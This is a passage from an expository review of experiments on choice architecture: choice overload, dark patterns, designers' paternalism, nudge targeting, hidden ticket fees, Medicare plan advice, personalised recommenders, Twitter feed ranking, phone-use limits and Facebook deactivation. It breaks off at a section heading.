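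Dean and colleagues ran an experiment to detect such cases. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 1,832 who passed a comprehension quiz. Each person made ten choices between a certain $3.50 and one or more amounts of money described in words, such as a string of additions and subtractions. One menu contained all twelve amounts, and the other nine contained one or two.

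On average, people kept the $3.50 more often when the menu was short, so there was no overload by the usual test. But some short menus contained an especially attractive sum. With 15 of the 78 short menus, people kept the $3.50 significantly less often than with the full menu, even though the full menu included every sum on those short menus. The effect held after a strict correction for making 78 comparisons.

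There were signs of overload even with two sums. Suppose each of three products, offered alone, attracts 20 per cent of people, and any two together attract 40 per cent. Then nobody likes more than one, so all three together should attract 60 per cent. By similar reasoning, participants offered two sums kept the $3.50 more often than their choices from one-sum menus implied they would. Some may have reasonably decided that the arithmetic wasn't worth a few extra cents, so the experiment is better evidence that long menus discourage people than that they make people worse off.

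### Experiments in which one option is best for everyone

*Age Effects and Heuristics in Decision Making* (Besedeš, Deck and colleagues, 2012) measured how often people choose the wrong option in a task that resembles choosing an insurance plan. Each option covered some types of card, and the screen showed how many cards of each type were in a deck of 100. Participants picked an option, then drew a card, and won $1 if the option covered it. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the option that covers the most cards in the deck, whatever their attitude to risk.

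The 127 participants, aged from 18 to over 80, chose the best of four options 47 per cent of the time, and an option within 10 per cent of the best 72 per cent of the time. With thirteen options, these figures fell to 35 and 58 per cent. People over 60 found the best option less often than those under 40 (32 per cent against 52 per cent across all tasks), and their choices worsened more with the longer menu. Older participants tended to count the types of card an option covered and ignore how common each type was, which is like choosing a drug plan by the number of drugs on its list.

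People who miss the best option more often don't always lose more. In *Decision-making Strategies and Performance among Seniors* (2011), Besedeš, Deck and colleagues report a paper-and-pencil version with 65 people at senior centres in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Participants started with $50 and lost $35 if the option they chose didn't cover the ball drawn from an urn.

| Options on the menu | Chose the best | Chose one in the top quarter | Progress from random choice to the best |
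|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 46% | 51% |
| 8 | 35% | 66% | 50% |
| 12 | 34% | 61% | 52% |

In the last column, 0 means doing no better than picking at random and 100 means always picking the best option. This score barely changed with menu length, but the longer menus contained better options, so people probably earned more from them. Given the experiment's payoffs, these figures imply that the average chance of avoiding the loss rose from about 56 per cent with four options to about 70 per cent with twelve. With random choice, it would also have risen, from about 47 to 55 per cent.

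These experiments show how errors increase as the menu grows. A planner also needs to know how much variety is worth, which the experiments can't show because all participants wanted the same thing, so a planner who knew the best option could have offered only that one.

### Splitting a long menu into short ones

A designer who doesn't want to remove options can break the choice into stages. In *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012) tested two ways to do this with 111 members of an online panel, 16 options and a $25 prize. In the tournament, people chose one option from each of four groups of four, then picked among the four winners. In the other version, they chose from four options, compared their choice with three new ones, and continued with the option they preferred until they had seen all 16.

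Participants found the best option 23 per cent of the time when they saw everything at once, 25 per cent when they carried a winner forward, and 36 per cent in the tournament. Carrying a winner forward barely helped because people became attached to their earlier choice. They were about as likely to keep an earlier choice with a 70 per cent chance of winning as to switch to a new option with an 80 per cent chance.

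Half of the participants still ranked the tournament last of the three, and 22 of the 30 who had done best in it preferred to see all the options at once. Besedeš and colleagues take this as a warning against letting people choose their own choice architecture. But the tournament took nearly twice as long as the single screen and raised the average chance of winning by only two percentage points, worth 50 cents, so someone who would rather save the time isn't obviously making a mistake.

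The tournament's advantage also shrank in a later experiment. In *Optimizing Choice Architectures*, Schneider, Deck and colleagues (2018) gave 120 Californian students a similar task and grouped them by their scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Overall, 76 per cent found the best option in the tournament and 74 per cent when they saw all 16 options at once. The lowest scorers did slightly worse in the tournament (55 per cent against 62), while the middle group did better (84 per cent against 74).

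The difference among low scorers wasn't statistically significant, but there is a simple reason to expect it. Although short menus make each choice easier for them, a tournament makes them choose too many times. The best option has to win in its own group and again in the final, so someone who picks correctly from four options 74 per cent of the time will pick correctly in both rounds only 55 per cent of the time.

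Students as a whole did worse when they saw one option at a time. When they rated the options on a scale from neutral to happy, their top-rated option was the best one 72 per cent of the time if they saw all the options together and 59 per cent of the time if they saw them separately. Students with high scores lost the most from seeing the options separately, perhaps because they had been making good use of the comparison.

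### Designs that pressure people to accept

None of these designs was meant to push people towards a particular option. Commercial interfaces often are, and some use dark patterns, which are layouts that get users to agree to things they would otherwise refuse. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published a randomised test of dark patterns in 2021, before several of the current bans took effect. They offered nearly 2,000 American adults an identity-protection plan with a free initial period followed by a monthly fee. Participants didn't know when they decided that the plan was fictitious.

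One group saw plain buttons to accept or decline, and 11 per cent accepted. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, with a recommended "accept" button, no immediate way to say no, and a follow-up question that made refusal sound careless. In that group, 26 per cent accepted. A third group also had to go through screens about identity theft before they could refuse, and 42 per cent accepted.

The mild version may be more worrying than the aggressive one. It more than doubled acceptance without provoking the same anger, so a company could use it with little fear of losing customers. It also worked better on people with less education. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately and found that hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were among the most effective.

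Whether the extra customers made a mistake depends partly on the technique. A person who accepts only because she misread a trick question has made a mistake by Bernheim's definition. Someone who gives in after the third screen may understand the offer perfectly and accept it to get rid of the screens, so her acceptance is poor evidence that she wants the plan even if she made no mistake.

### People in charge of other people's menus

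Experiments show that ordinary people are biased when they design someone else's menu, even when they have nothing to sell. In *Projective Paternalism* (2019), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels asked participants to decide which payments another person could choose between, where taking more money sooner meant getting less in total. Participants could offer advice and leave every option available, but they frequently removed the options that paid the most early on, believing that this helped the other person.

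Ambuehl and his co-authors found that more patient designers imposed more patience on others and were more confident that the limits did good. This fits the explanation that designers treat their own preferences as right for everybody. If designers who regretted their own impatience had instead removed the options that tempted them, impatient designers would have imposed the strictest limits. Telling designers what other people chose, and what mistakes they made, changed how strict the limits were but didn't weaken the link between the limits and the designers' own preferences.

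Designers intervened slightly more often when both payments were moved into the future, even though they correctly predicted that people would then choose more patiently. Many economists think that people overvalue money they can have immediately, which implies that delaying both payments should remove much of the temptation and with it the reason to intervene. But designers also chose more patiently for themselves when both payments were delayed, and they seem to have raised the standard for everyone else accordingly.

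The same pattern appeared in their policy views, where lighter drinkers were more in favour of higher alcohol taxes. Participants intervened much less often when the experimenters fixed the other person's goals, leaving only the way to reach them open to disagreement.

Designers give people more freedom when they think those people understand the choice. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), Grossmann had one participant choose between a safe €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average, while another, the designer, decided whether to allow the choice or impose an option. The designer always knew the odds of the lottery. When the chooser knew them too, designers intervened over 60 per cent less often than when the chooser did not.

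When they could, about 80 per cent of designers told the chooser the odds, but the exceptions are more relevant to platforms. Designers who imposed an option were 30 percentage points less likely to share the odds. Designers were 13 points less likely to share them if they thought an uninformed chooser would be more likely to pick the option the designers themselves preferred. Only about 3 per cent appeared to withhold information to justify intervening.

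Grossmann also told some designers what a fully informed chooser would have wanted. Even then, the designers' own preferences counted about as much as the chooser's. Designers also favoured safety. When designer and chooser both preferred the safe €15, designers who intervened imposed it 80 per cent of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed the lottery only 52 per cent of the time. This difference goes beyond designers projecting their own tastes and may reflect a fear of causing regret.

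The people in these experiments had good intentions and earned no commission, but they still fell short of the impartial planner in the economic models. They did best when choosers lacked information, which they mostly supplied. When preferences differed, they tended to treat the difference as an error. Product managers have professional training and usage data that these participants lacked, but in the first experiment better data about choosers didn't correct this tendency.

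### When a nudge moves the wrong people

A designer can add a label instead of removing options. Researchers usually call such a nudge successful if it moves average behaviour in the intended direction. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) show why this test can be misleading in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*

Suppose half of shoppers pay no attention to their health and overvalue a sugary drink by $1. The other half think about their health a great deal and value the drink correctly. The first group ignores a warning label, but the label makes the second group undervalue the drink by 60 cents. The average error falls from 50 cents too high to 20 cents too high, and people buy fewer sugary drinks. But the first group still overvalues the drink by $1, and people in the second group now skip drinks they would have enjoyed.

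The harm from an error grows with its square, because a shopper who overvalues drinks by twice as much makes about twice as many bad purchases, and the average bad purchase is twice as bad. The squared errors of the two groups are 1 and 0 before the label and 1 and 0.36 after it, so the total loss is 36 per cent larger.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose two-thirds of people overvalue a product by $1 and one-third undervalue it by $1. If accurate information halves the first group's error and removes the second's, average demand doesn't change, but the loss falls by five-sixths. Sales data alone would not show this improvement.

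Allcott and colleagues tested real label designs in two online experiments. In one, 1,267 American car owners said how much they would pay to lease cars with and without fuel-economy labels. The researchers had already asked the owners how far they drove and what they would pay if petrol were free, and used the answers to calculate what each car should have been worth to them. In the other experiment, 2,619 people recruited through Facebook chose between sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives, and about a fifth of them received a 12-pack they had chosen.

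On average, people overvalued the less efficient car by $135 a year, and its extra carbon emissions cost society another $50. The labels reduced what people would pay for it by an average of $59. But the reduction varied greatly from person to person, with a standard deviation of $174, and it wasn't reliably larger for those who overvalued the car most. In the researchers' model, the average reduction was worth $4.36 per vehicle per year, but the added variation cost $4.43. The net loss of 7 cents is too small to distinguish from zero, so the labels apparently had no net benefit, even though most evaluations would report their average effect as a success.

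The drink labels did better. People overvalued a sugary 12-pack by an estimated $2.56, and the cost to the health system added $1.22. The labels reduced what people would pay by 43 cents on average. In the researchers' formula, that shift in the average is worth about 17 cents per person choosing, and the scatter costs about 7 cents. If a well-designed tax already kept overall consumption at the right level, only the 7-cent cost would remain. This case matters in practice because cars and soft drinks already face taxes or fuel standards in some places.

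The drink label with graphic images reduced demand more than the other two, but it was also the worst targeted. Its effect on people who said they "definitely" drank sugary drinks more often than they should was just over a third as large as its effect on everyone else. The average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid the graphic label on a 12-pack, but $2 to have a magnified nutrition label.

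The conclusions about drinks rest on the strong assumption that a nutrition quiz and one question about self-control reveal how far a person overvalues a drink. In the car experiment, the benchmark came from participants' own answers, and nobody leased a car. The researchers also dropped 822 people with extreme answers, though including them gave similar but much less precise estimates. The exact figures therefore won't carry over to real showrooms, as the researchers acknowledge, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any ranking, default or warning that affects some people more than others.

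### Higher stakes and repeated choices

Most of these decisions were worth a few dollars, and people might take more care over a pension. Besedeš and colleagues repeated four of their card tasks with 63 new participants and prizes of $10 instead of $1. People spent 22 per cent longer on each decision but chose no better. Those under 40 found the best option 57 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent at the lower stakes, and those over 60 found it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent. Still, $10 is far less than the cost of a bad insurance plan, and participants could not ask a relative or wait overnight before choosing.

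Repetition might matter more than money. A shopper who passes the same 24 jams every week will soon find one she likes, so overload on her first visit will do her little harm. People learn about insurance more slowly, because a customer who stays healthy finds out almost nothing about whether her plan was a good one. People in the card task also learned little from each result. They saw whether they had won after each draw, but one lucky card is weak evidence that an option is good. A half-hour experiment can't show which of these patterns a real market will follow.

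The same goes for pressure and labels. Participants who resented an aggressive interface had no account to close, and those who accepted the identity-protection plan never had to decide whether to keep paying for it. In the drinks experiment, the labels appeared on the screen but not on the 12-packs delivered to people's homes. Someone who saw the same warning on every bottle might gradually learn from it or stop noticing it within a month.

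## Field experiments on shopping and insurance sites

StubHub, an American website for reselling event tickets, adds a fee of about 15 per cent to the seller's price. In August 2015, after 20 months of including this fee in every price on the site, the company hid it from half of its American visitors until checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. Several million people visited the site during the experiment, and buyers spent their own money.

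Hiding the fee raised spending per visitor by almost 21 per cent. Visitors were 14 per cent more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4 per cent more. They bought slightly fewer seats but better ones, with a greater share in rows A to D, nearest the stage. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28 per cent of the extra revenue to people choosing more expensive seats. The true share is probably larger, because the lower initial prices would also have attracted buyers of cheap tickets, whose purchases lower the average.

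### An error that changes which product people choose

The shift to better seats shows that an error about price can affect people who would have bought a ticket anyway. Suppose two sellers list seats at $100 and $120, and StubHub adds a 15% fee. The seats then cost $115 and $138, so the better one costs $23 more, but it appears to cost only $20 more if the fee is hidden. A buyer who would pay $21 extra for the better view chooses the $120 seat if StubHub hides the fee and the $100 seat if it doesn't. A flat fee of $15 wouldn't have this effect, because the difference would still be $20. So even when people misperceive the same attribute of every product, they can choose the wrong one if the error grows with the price.

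Buyers saw the full price before they paid. Visitors who saw no fee at first were more likely to click on a ticket (28 per cent against 24), but less likely to buy once they reached the last page (19 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of those who had seen full prices throughout). Fewer than a quarter went back to look for cheaper seats. The buyers who carried on knew what their own seats cost, but they had compared them with other seats using prices that left out the fee. To correct this, they would have had to return to the listings and add the fee to each price themselves.

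The experiment measured only spending, and the extra spending overstates the loss of welfare. A buyer who ignores a 15% fee and picks a $120 seat over a $100 one must value the better view at $20 or more. She spends $23 more than she would have on the cheaper seat, so she loses at most $3. A buyer who would have stayed at home had she seen the full price loses at most the fee, which is $15 on a $100 ticket. These limits assume that buyers know how much they will enjoy the event and the view. Buyers who overestimate their enjoyment could lose much more.

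Experience reduced the effect of hiding the fee only a little. Hiding it raised spending by 15 per cent among people who had visited at least ten times before, compared with about 22 per cent among new visitors. After the experiment, StubHub hid the fee from everybody. Over the next three months, buyers who had already encountered the hidden fee spent as much as those encountering it for the first time, so they apparently hadn't learned from earlier purchases to allow for it. Sellers adapted by listing relatively more front-row seats, although the new American football season also changed what was on sale that September.

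Visitors in 2015 were used to full prices, so the hidden fee may have surprised them in a way that wouldn't last, but an earlier experiment makes this less likely. In 2012, when StubHub normally hid its fees, it showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. People were about 12 per cent less likely to buy tickets for those matches, and they chose from a cheaper part of the range. This evidence is weaker because it covers only 99 matches, and the difference in purchases falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

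Hidden charges don't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues discuss a trial by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter that hid the surcharge for 3D films until the checkout for some of the more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema. More customers started to buy when the surcharge was hidden, but more gave up when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. The cinema's customers usually had one film in mind, so they could correct their mistake by looking at a single price. StubHub's customers had to compare a whole list of tickets again, which may be why rules that require full prices from the start matter more on sites with many similar products.

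### Letters about the cost of drug insurance

Two trials in American health insurance made prices easier to compare, whereas StubHub had made them harder to compare. Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65, leaves prescription drug cover to private plans, and each person's costs depend on the drugs they take. Studies of claims data had suggested that many people pay more than they need to. In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2012) tested whether a letter could help.

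People choosing a Medicare drug plan could already get a free comparison based on their own prescriptions, from Medicare's website or its help line. When a research assistant posing as a patient's relative phoned the help line 12 times, the staff consistently entered the patient's drugs, identified a cheap plan and offered to enrol the patient. But in a national survey, only 18 per cent of people with drug plans had ever looked at such a comparison. Kling and his co-authors call the gap between the information available to people and the information they use "comparison friction".

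The trial followed 406 hospital patients in Wisconsin, who had 54 plans to choose from. In December 2006, half received a letter giving the predicted cost of their current plan for the following year, the name and cost of the cheapest plan, the amount they would save by switching, and the deadline. A printout listed the cost of every other plan. The rest received a letter with the address of Medicare's website.

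Twenty-eight per cent of those who received the personal figures switched plans, compared with 17 per cent of the others. The letter reduced predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year, including people who didn't switch. That is about 5 per cent of what people were paying and a fifth of what they could have saved if everyone had moved to the cheapest plan. Only 9 per cent of recipients chose the cheapest plan, so many of those who switched seem to have considered other plans on the list or features other than cost.

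These are savings in predicted spending, which assume that people keep taking the same drugs. When Kling and colleagues asked a year later what people had actually taken, the estimated saving was $137, but the standard error was $217, so the true saving could easily have been zero. A cheaper plan is also not necessarily better. They found no significant change in satisfaction, and recipients were no more likely than the others to switch again the next year, but the sample was too small to rule out a slight fall in quality.

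### Advice that changes what people value

The letter corrected an error about price and left recipients to decide how much price should matter. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested a tool that also included advice on how much weight to give price. They recruited 1,185 patients of a large medical group in California during the enrolment period in late 2016 and randomly assigned them to three groups.

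The first group received links to public sources of help. The second could use a website that imported their prescriptions and listed every plan with its predicted cost and Medicare quality rating (up to five stars). The third group's version of the website also gave each plan a score out of 100 and labeled the top three "recommended for you."

| Outcome | Links only | Costs and ratings | Costs, ratings and score |
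|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plan | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Very satisfied with the process of choosing | 39% | 45% | 47% |
| Average fall in predicted yearly cost | $112 | about $160 | $206 |

For the group that saw only costs and ratings, all of these differences from the first group could be due to chance. The score had a clearer effect. Saving time doesn't explain it, because the share of people who spent more than an hour deciding was 8 percentage points higher with the score than with links alone.

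The software calculated the score from costs and star ratings that the second group could also see, so the score added no new facts, and both groups saw the plans in the same order. Bundorf and colleagues therefore conclude that the score changed how people valued the features of a plan. They estimate that an extra star was worth about $740 to people who saw only the facts, and much less to people who also saw the score. People who saw the score also put less weight on well-known insurers' names.

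This may mean that people didn't know how much to care about quality ratings and the score helped them work it out, which would correct a misperceived taste. They may also have adopted the preferences of whoever wrote the formula, which didn't account for how much a particular person minded risk or poor customer service. Or they may have followed the recommendation to avoid more arithmetic, without changing their minds. Their choices would look much the same in all three cases.

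This uncertainty also affects estimates of the advice's value. By one calculation in the paper, which counts only cost, people would pay on average between $129 and $239 a year more in the plans they would choose for themselves than in the recommended ones. By another, people who choose without the tool lose $82 a year, and people who see only costs and ratings lose $55. The second calculation also counts quality and brand, but it assumes that people's true tastes are the ones they reveal after seeing the score. Both estimates rely on the researchers' judgement rather than on the assumption that unaided buyers know their own tastes.

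Bundorf and colleagues warn that making the score more personal by learning its weights from the choices of similar customers, as shopping sites do, would reproduce those customers' mistakes.

### Who takes the advice

The researchers invited 29,451 people, and only 4 per cent joined. Those who joined were younger, richer and more used to going online than those who didn't, even though everyone invited came from one of the wealthiest parts of the country. About a fifth of the participants with access to the tool never opened it.

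In the group with the score, people who used the tool were 27 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who didn't. The random assignment shows that the tool caused only 10 points of this difference. The other 17 points arose because the people who logged in were already keen shoppers, who would have switched more often even without the tool. A website that simply compared users with non-users would have estimated the tool's effect at almost three times its actual size.

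Bundorf and colleagues also used a machine-learning method to predict who would respond most to the tool. They estimate that it would have raised switching by 3 to 4 percentage points more among people who declined the invitation than among those who accepted. The predicted effects were largest for people who made little use of their online medical records. These estimates are only suggestive, because the trial was too small to establish that the tool's effect differed between people.

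The letters in Wisconsin required less effort from recipients, who didn't have to log in to anything. People without a college degree saved an estimated $129 a year, somewhat more than the average. But the Wisconsin recipients had also agreed to take part in a study, so neither trial shows what would happen if Medicare sent personalized figures to everyone.

### What personalised rankings are worth to shoppers

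A recommender reaches people who would never ask for advice, because everyone who opens the site sees some ranking. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) studied an experiment at Wayfair, a large online furniture retailer, that compared personalised rankings with a single list of bestsellers. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

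To estimate whether shoppers gained, Donnelly and colleagues fitted a model of how people search and how the retailer ranks its products. They inferred from it that the algorithm gave some weight to profit, the conflict of interest identified as a risk in the theoretical models. Even so, they estimate that personalised rankings increased consumer surplus. They suggest that retailers may generally have reason to serve shoppers well because satisfied customers come back.

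Uğurel and Yabe (2026) summarize the gains as substantial but uneven in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. Some unevenness is expected when the alternative is a bestseller list, because a shopper who wants the most popular grey sofa finds it at the top either way, while someone looking for a green velvet one might give up before reaching it on the list.

Unlike the estimates for the insurance tool, this one relies on revealed preference, so it assumes that shoppers know their tastes and judge the products correctly, at least on average. If the algorithm had learned to show sofas that look more comfortable in photographs than they are, the extra purchases would still count as gains. Data on returns, or on satisfaction some months later, could show whether that had happened.

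A ranking that gives weight to profit can be better for shoppers than a list of bestsellers but worse than a ranking designed to benefit them. *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems* uses estimates from experimental data on films to simulate seven ways of ordering recommendations. In the simulation, the order that maximised profit gave consumers 8 per cent less surplus than the orders designed to benefit them. This simulation, too, measures surplus by what people choose and pay.

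### Being shown a film and learning about it

Personalised rankings could increase purchases only by making suitable products more visible, or they could also change what people think of those products. A comparison with bestsellers can't separate these effects, because the personalised products are both more prominent and better suited to the shopper. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment that separates them, using the non-commercial film site MovieLens.

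For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site would have recommended most strongly into three sets. The site could recommend films from the first set as usual. It didn't recommend films from the second, but surveys asked users how much they expected to like some of them, which brought those films to their attention without revealing how strongly the site would recommend them. The third set was a control, with no recommendations or survey questions.

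Over six months, people watched 1.2 per cent of the films in the control set, about 1.4 per cent of those they saw only in surveys, and about 3 per cent of those in the recommended set. So most of the effect of a recommendation came from something other than reminding people that the film exists. Recommendations also made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to open a film's page and read about it, compared with 1.2 per cent for control films. The survey questions had no such effect.

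The surveys asked people how good they expected a film to be and how sure they were. When people had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. The researchers could observe this only for films that people still hadn't watched, so they probably missed the cases where a recommendation changed someone's mind most.

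The effects of attention and information are not fully separated. A survey question mentions a film briefly, while a recommendation can stay on the screen through several visits and is one click away from the film's details. Some of the apparent effect of information may therefore come from repeated exposure.

More importantly for welfare, the beliefs, page visits and viewing that Aridor and colleagues measured don't show whether users made better choices, because a belief can move towards the site's prediction without becoming more accurate. Asking people to rate the film afterwards wouldn't fully resolve this, because displayed predictions influence ratings too. MovieLens has no reason to mislead its users, but a commercial site could use the same influence over beliefs to make an unsuitable product look like a good match.

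### When the recommender learns from the intervention

On a site with a recommender, a designer's intervention affects users and also changes the data from which the algorithm learns. All these trials consider only the effect on users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which the change in data seems to have reversed the intended effect.

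A large short-video platform wanted to discourage late-night viewing. For a randomly chosen group of users, it gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to get some sleep. During the week of the campaign, these users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75 per cent and their total use of the platform by 2.18 per cent. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

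Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because it seldom showed them any, it collected little evidence of its mistake. The campaign put celebrities into their feeds, the users responded, and the algorithm then recommended more similar videos. The platform's records of what it showed people before and after the campaign fit this account. But the experiment randomly assigned people to the campaign, not to the later change in the algorithm, so the evidence that viewing increased is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

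The outcome here is engagement, which could have risen for good or bad reasons, as in the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Luo and his co-authors describe the algorithm's change as a better match between users and content, but the platform's managers had initially thought these users would be better off sleeping.

Similarly, if a shopping site adds a warning to expensive credit offers and curious customers click on the warning, a recommender that treats every click as interest may show them more credit offers. An experiment that compares purchases while the warning is on the screen could miss this if the algorithm changes its recommendations only after the experiment ends.

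## Field experiments on feeds and phone use

The video platform that campaigned against late-night viewing could measure how much extra time its users spent watching, but not how much of that time they were glad to have spent. Other researchers have asked users directly, or have let people restrict, reorder or give up their feeds and measured what changed.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

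In early 2023, Twitter ranked the posts in each user's feed by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Its own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from accounts they follow. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether people also preferred the posts that Twitter ranked highest.

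Over two weeks that February, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each user followed. Users then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one, what its author seemed to feel and how it made them feel. For political posts, they also said which side the post favoured and whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

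If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the engagement-ranked posts scored 0.53 on average and the chronological ones 0.51. Among political posts, the engagement-ranked ones scored lower, at 0.47 against 0.52. The engagement ranking also raised the share of posts that attacked the opposing political side from 8.5 to 11.6 per cent, and readers felt angrier afterwards. They also felt slightly happier, so stronger emotions don't prove that the ranking served people badly. The scores are more telling, because the ranking kept people on the site for longer but gave them hardly more of what they said they wanted and, among political posts, less of it.

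To see what a more reflective feed might contain, Milli and colleagues kept the ten posts each user most wanted out of the roughly twenty that user had judged. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping posts by the other political side, including its attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Earlier research on Facebook had found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side more deliberately, in which case more reflection wouldn't change this.

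The side effect depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. Users could give only three answers, and an average score above 0.5 means that they said "yes" to more than half of the posts. Many users must have said "yes" to more than ten posts, so the ones they were shown were picked from those at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of non-hostile posts, the feed contained far fewer hostile posts and no longer tilted further towards the user's own side. A designer can therefore use a second goal to choose among posts that a user rated equally, without overriding the user's answers.

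The exercise can't show how much users would gain from such a feed, because the answers used to select the posts can't also test them independently. The pool was also small, and half of it came from Twitter's engagement ranking, so the side effect might not appear with a wider choice of posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults ranked news posts for themselves. Their feeds differed more from an engagement-maximising order than random feeds did, but their exposure to opposing political views was about the same.

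Even the chronological feed does not purely reflect deliberate choice, because people often follow accounts that an algorithm has recommended. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. According to Nature Asia, people with the algorithmic feed engaged more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off for people who already had it had very little effect on their views or the accounts they followed. Both studies describe ranking systems from 2023, so their findings about political content may not hold for X today.

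### Habit and self-control

People can easily tell a researcher that they want worthier reading, whether or not they would choose it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, instead offered people money and tools to change their behaviour. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Without any intervention, the total was nearly two and a half hours a day.

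The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. The bonus treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The limit treatment let them set a daily maximum for each app. They usually couldn't override a limit once they reached it, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day.

The bonus cut app use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. After the payments stopped, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This indicates a habit, since people responding only to the money would have returned to their old usage immediately.

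Participants also learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. Using the apps less one week makes them easier to resist the next, so someone who took her own habit into account would have cut down early. Participants knew that they were forming a habit, since they correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects. But their early reduction was only 12 per cent of what the economists' model implied for someone who acted on that knowledge, and it may have been zero.

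Offering people limits on their phone use tests for self-control problems, because someone who always does what she planned has no use for a limit. Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78 per cent of those offered them set limits that restricted their use, and kept them into the final weeks. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants could have removed their limits with a day's notice, and most continued to endorse them week after week. This is better evidence of a considered preference than a single resolution would be, and it weakens the objection that limits merely favour what a person wants when she sets them over what she wants while scrolling.

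To estimate the total effect of self-control problems, Allcott and his co-authors combined the two results in a model. A person who spends 22 minutes less on the apps today is less drawn to them tomorrow, so she cuts down further. In the long run, removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent. This assumes that the limits removed the whole problem; if they removed only part of it, the true reduction would be larger.

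On average, people predicted their own use well. Those who received neither treatment underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. Individuals may have made bigger errors that cancelled out, but the average suggests that people mostly know how long they will scroll, and that the main problem isn't a mistaken forecast like the gym member's. They know, but would like to scroll less. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, a user who foresees this visits only if she expects to gain overall, so an app can waste nearly a third of her time there and still be worth having.

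The 31 per cent is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants had volunteered, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. *Digital addiction*, a Brookings policy brief by the same economists, puts the share at about one-third, but that estimate also comes from the 2020 experiment. The six apps did not include TikTok, and the experiment can't show how people would limit their use of today's short-video feeds.

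### Going without Facebook or Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections and found a small but real improvement in how they felt. If a large share of use is unwanted, one might expect a larger improvement.

A much larger pair of experiments followed in 2020, in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared people who deactivated an app for the six weeks before the presidential election with people who deactivated it for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move someone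 from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* compares these effects with that of an average psychological intervention. The Facebook effect is about 22 per cent as large, and the Instagram effect about 15 per cent. (The university's caption swaps the two figures, which doesn't fit the effects in the study.) The effects are respectable for something free that anyone can do, but much smaller than popular accounts of social media suggest.

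The effects may be larger for some people than the average suggests. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but these patterns are from exploratory analysis and other studies would need to confirm them. With over 35,000 participants, the overall effects are unlikely to be due to chance, though mood was self-reported.

Deactivating an app can have a small effect even when people have a serious self-control problem, because it removes the minutes they value along with those they regret. The bonus in the *Digital Addiction* experiment reduced use without ending it, but had no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. It did improve concentration, and both the bonus and the limits brought screen time closer to what people considered ideal.

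Deactivation experiments test what happens when one person leaves a platform and her friends stay. She loses her feed, but the people around her still plan parties on the platform and talk about what they saw there. The experiments can't show whether she would be better off if everybody left.

### Paying for everyone to leave

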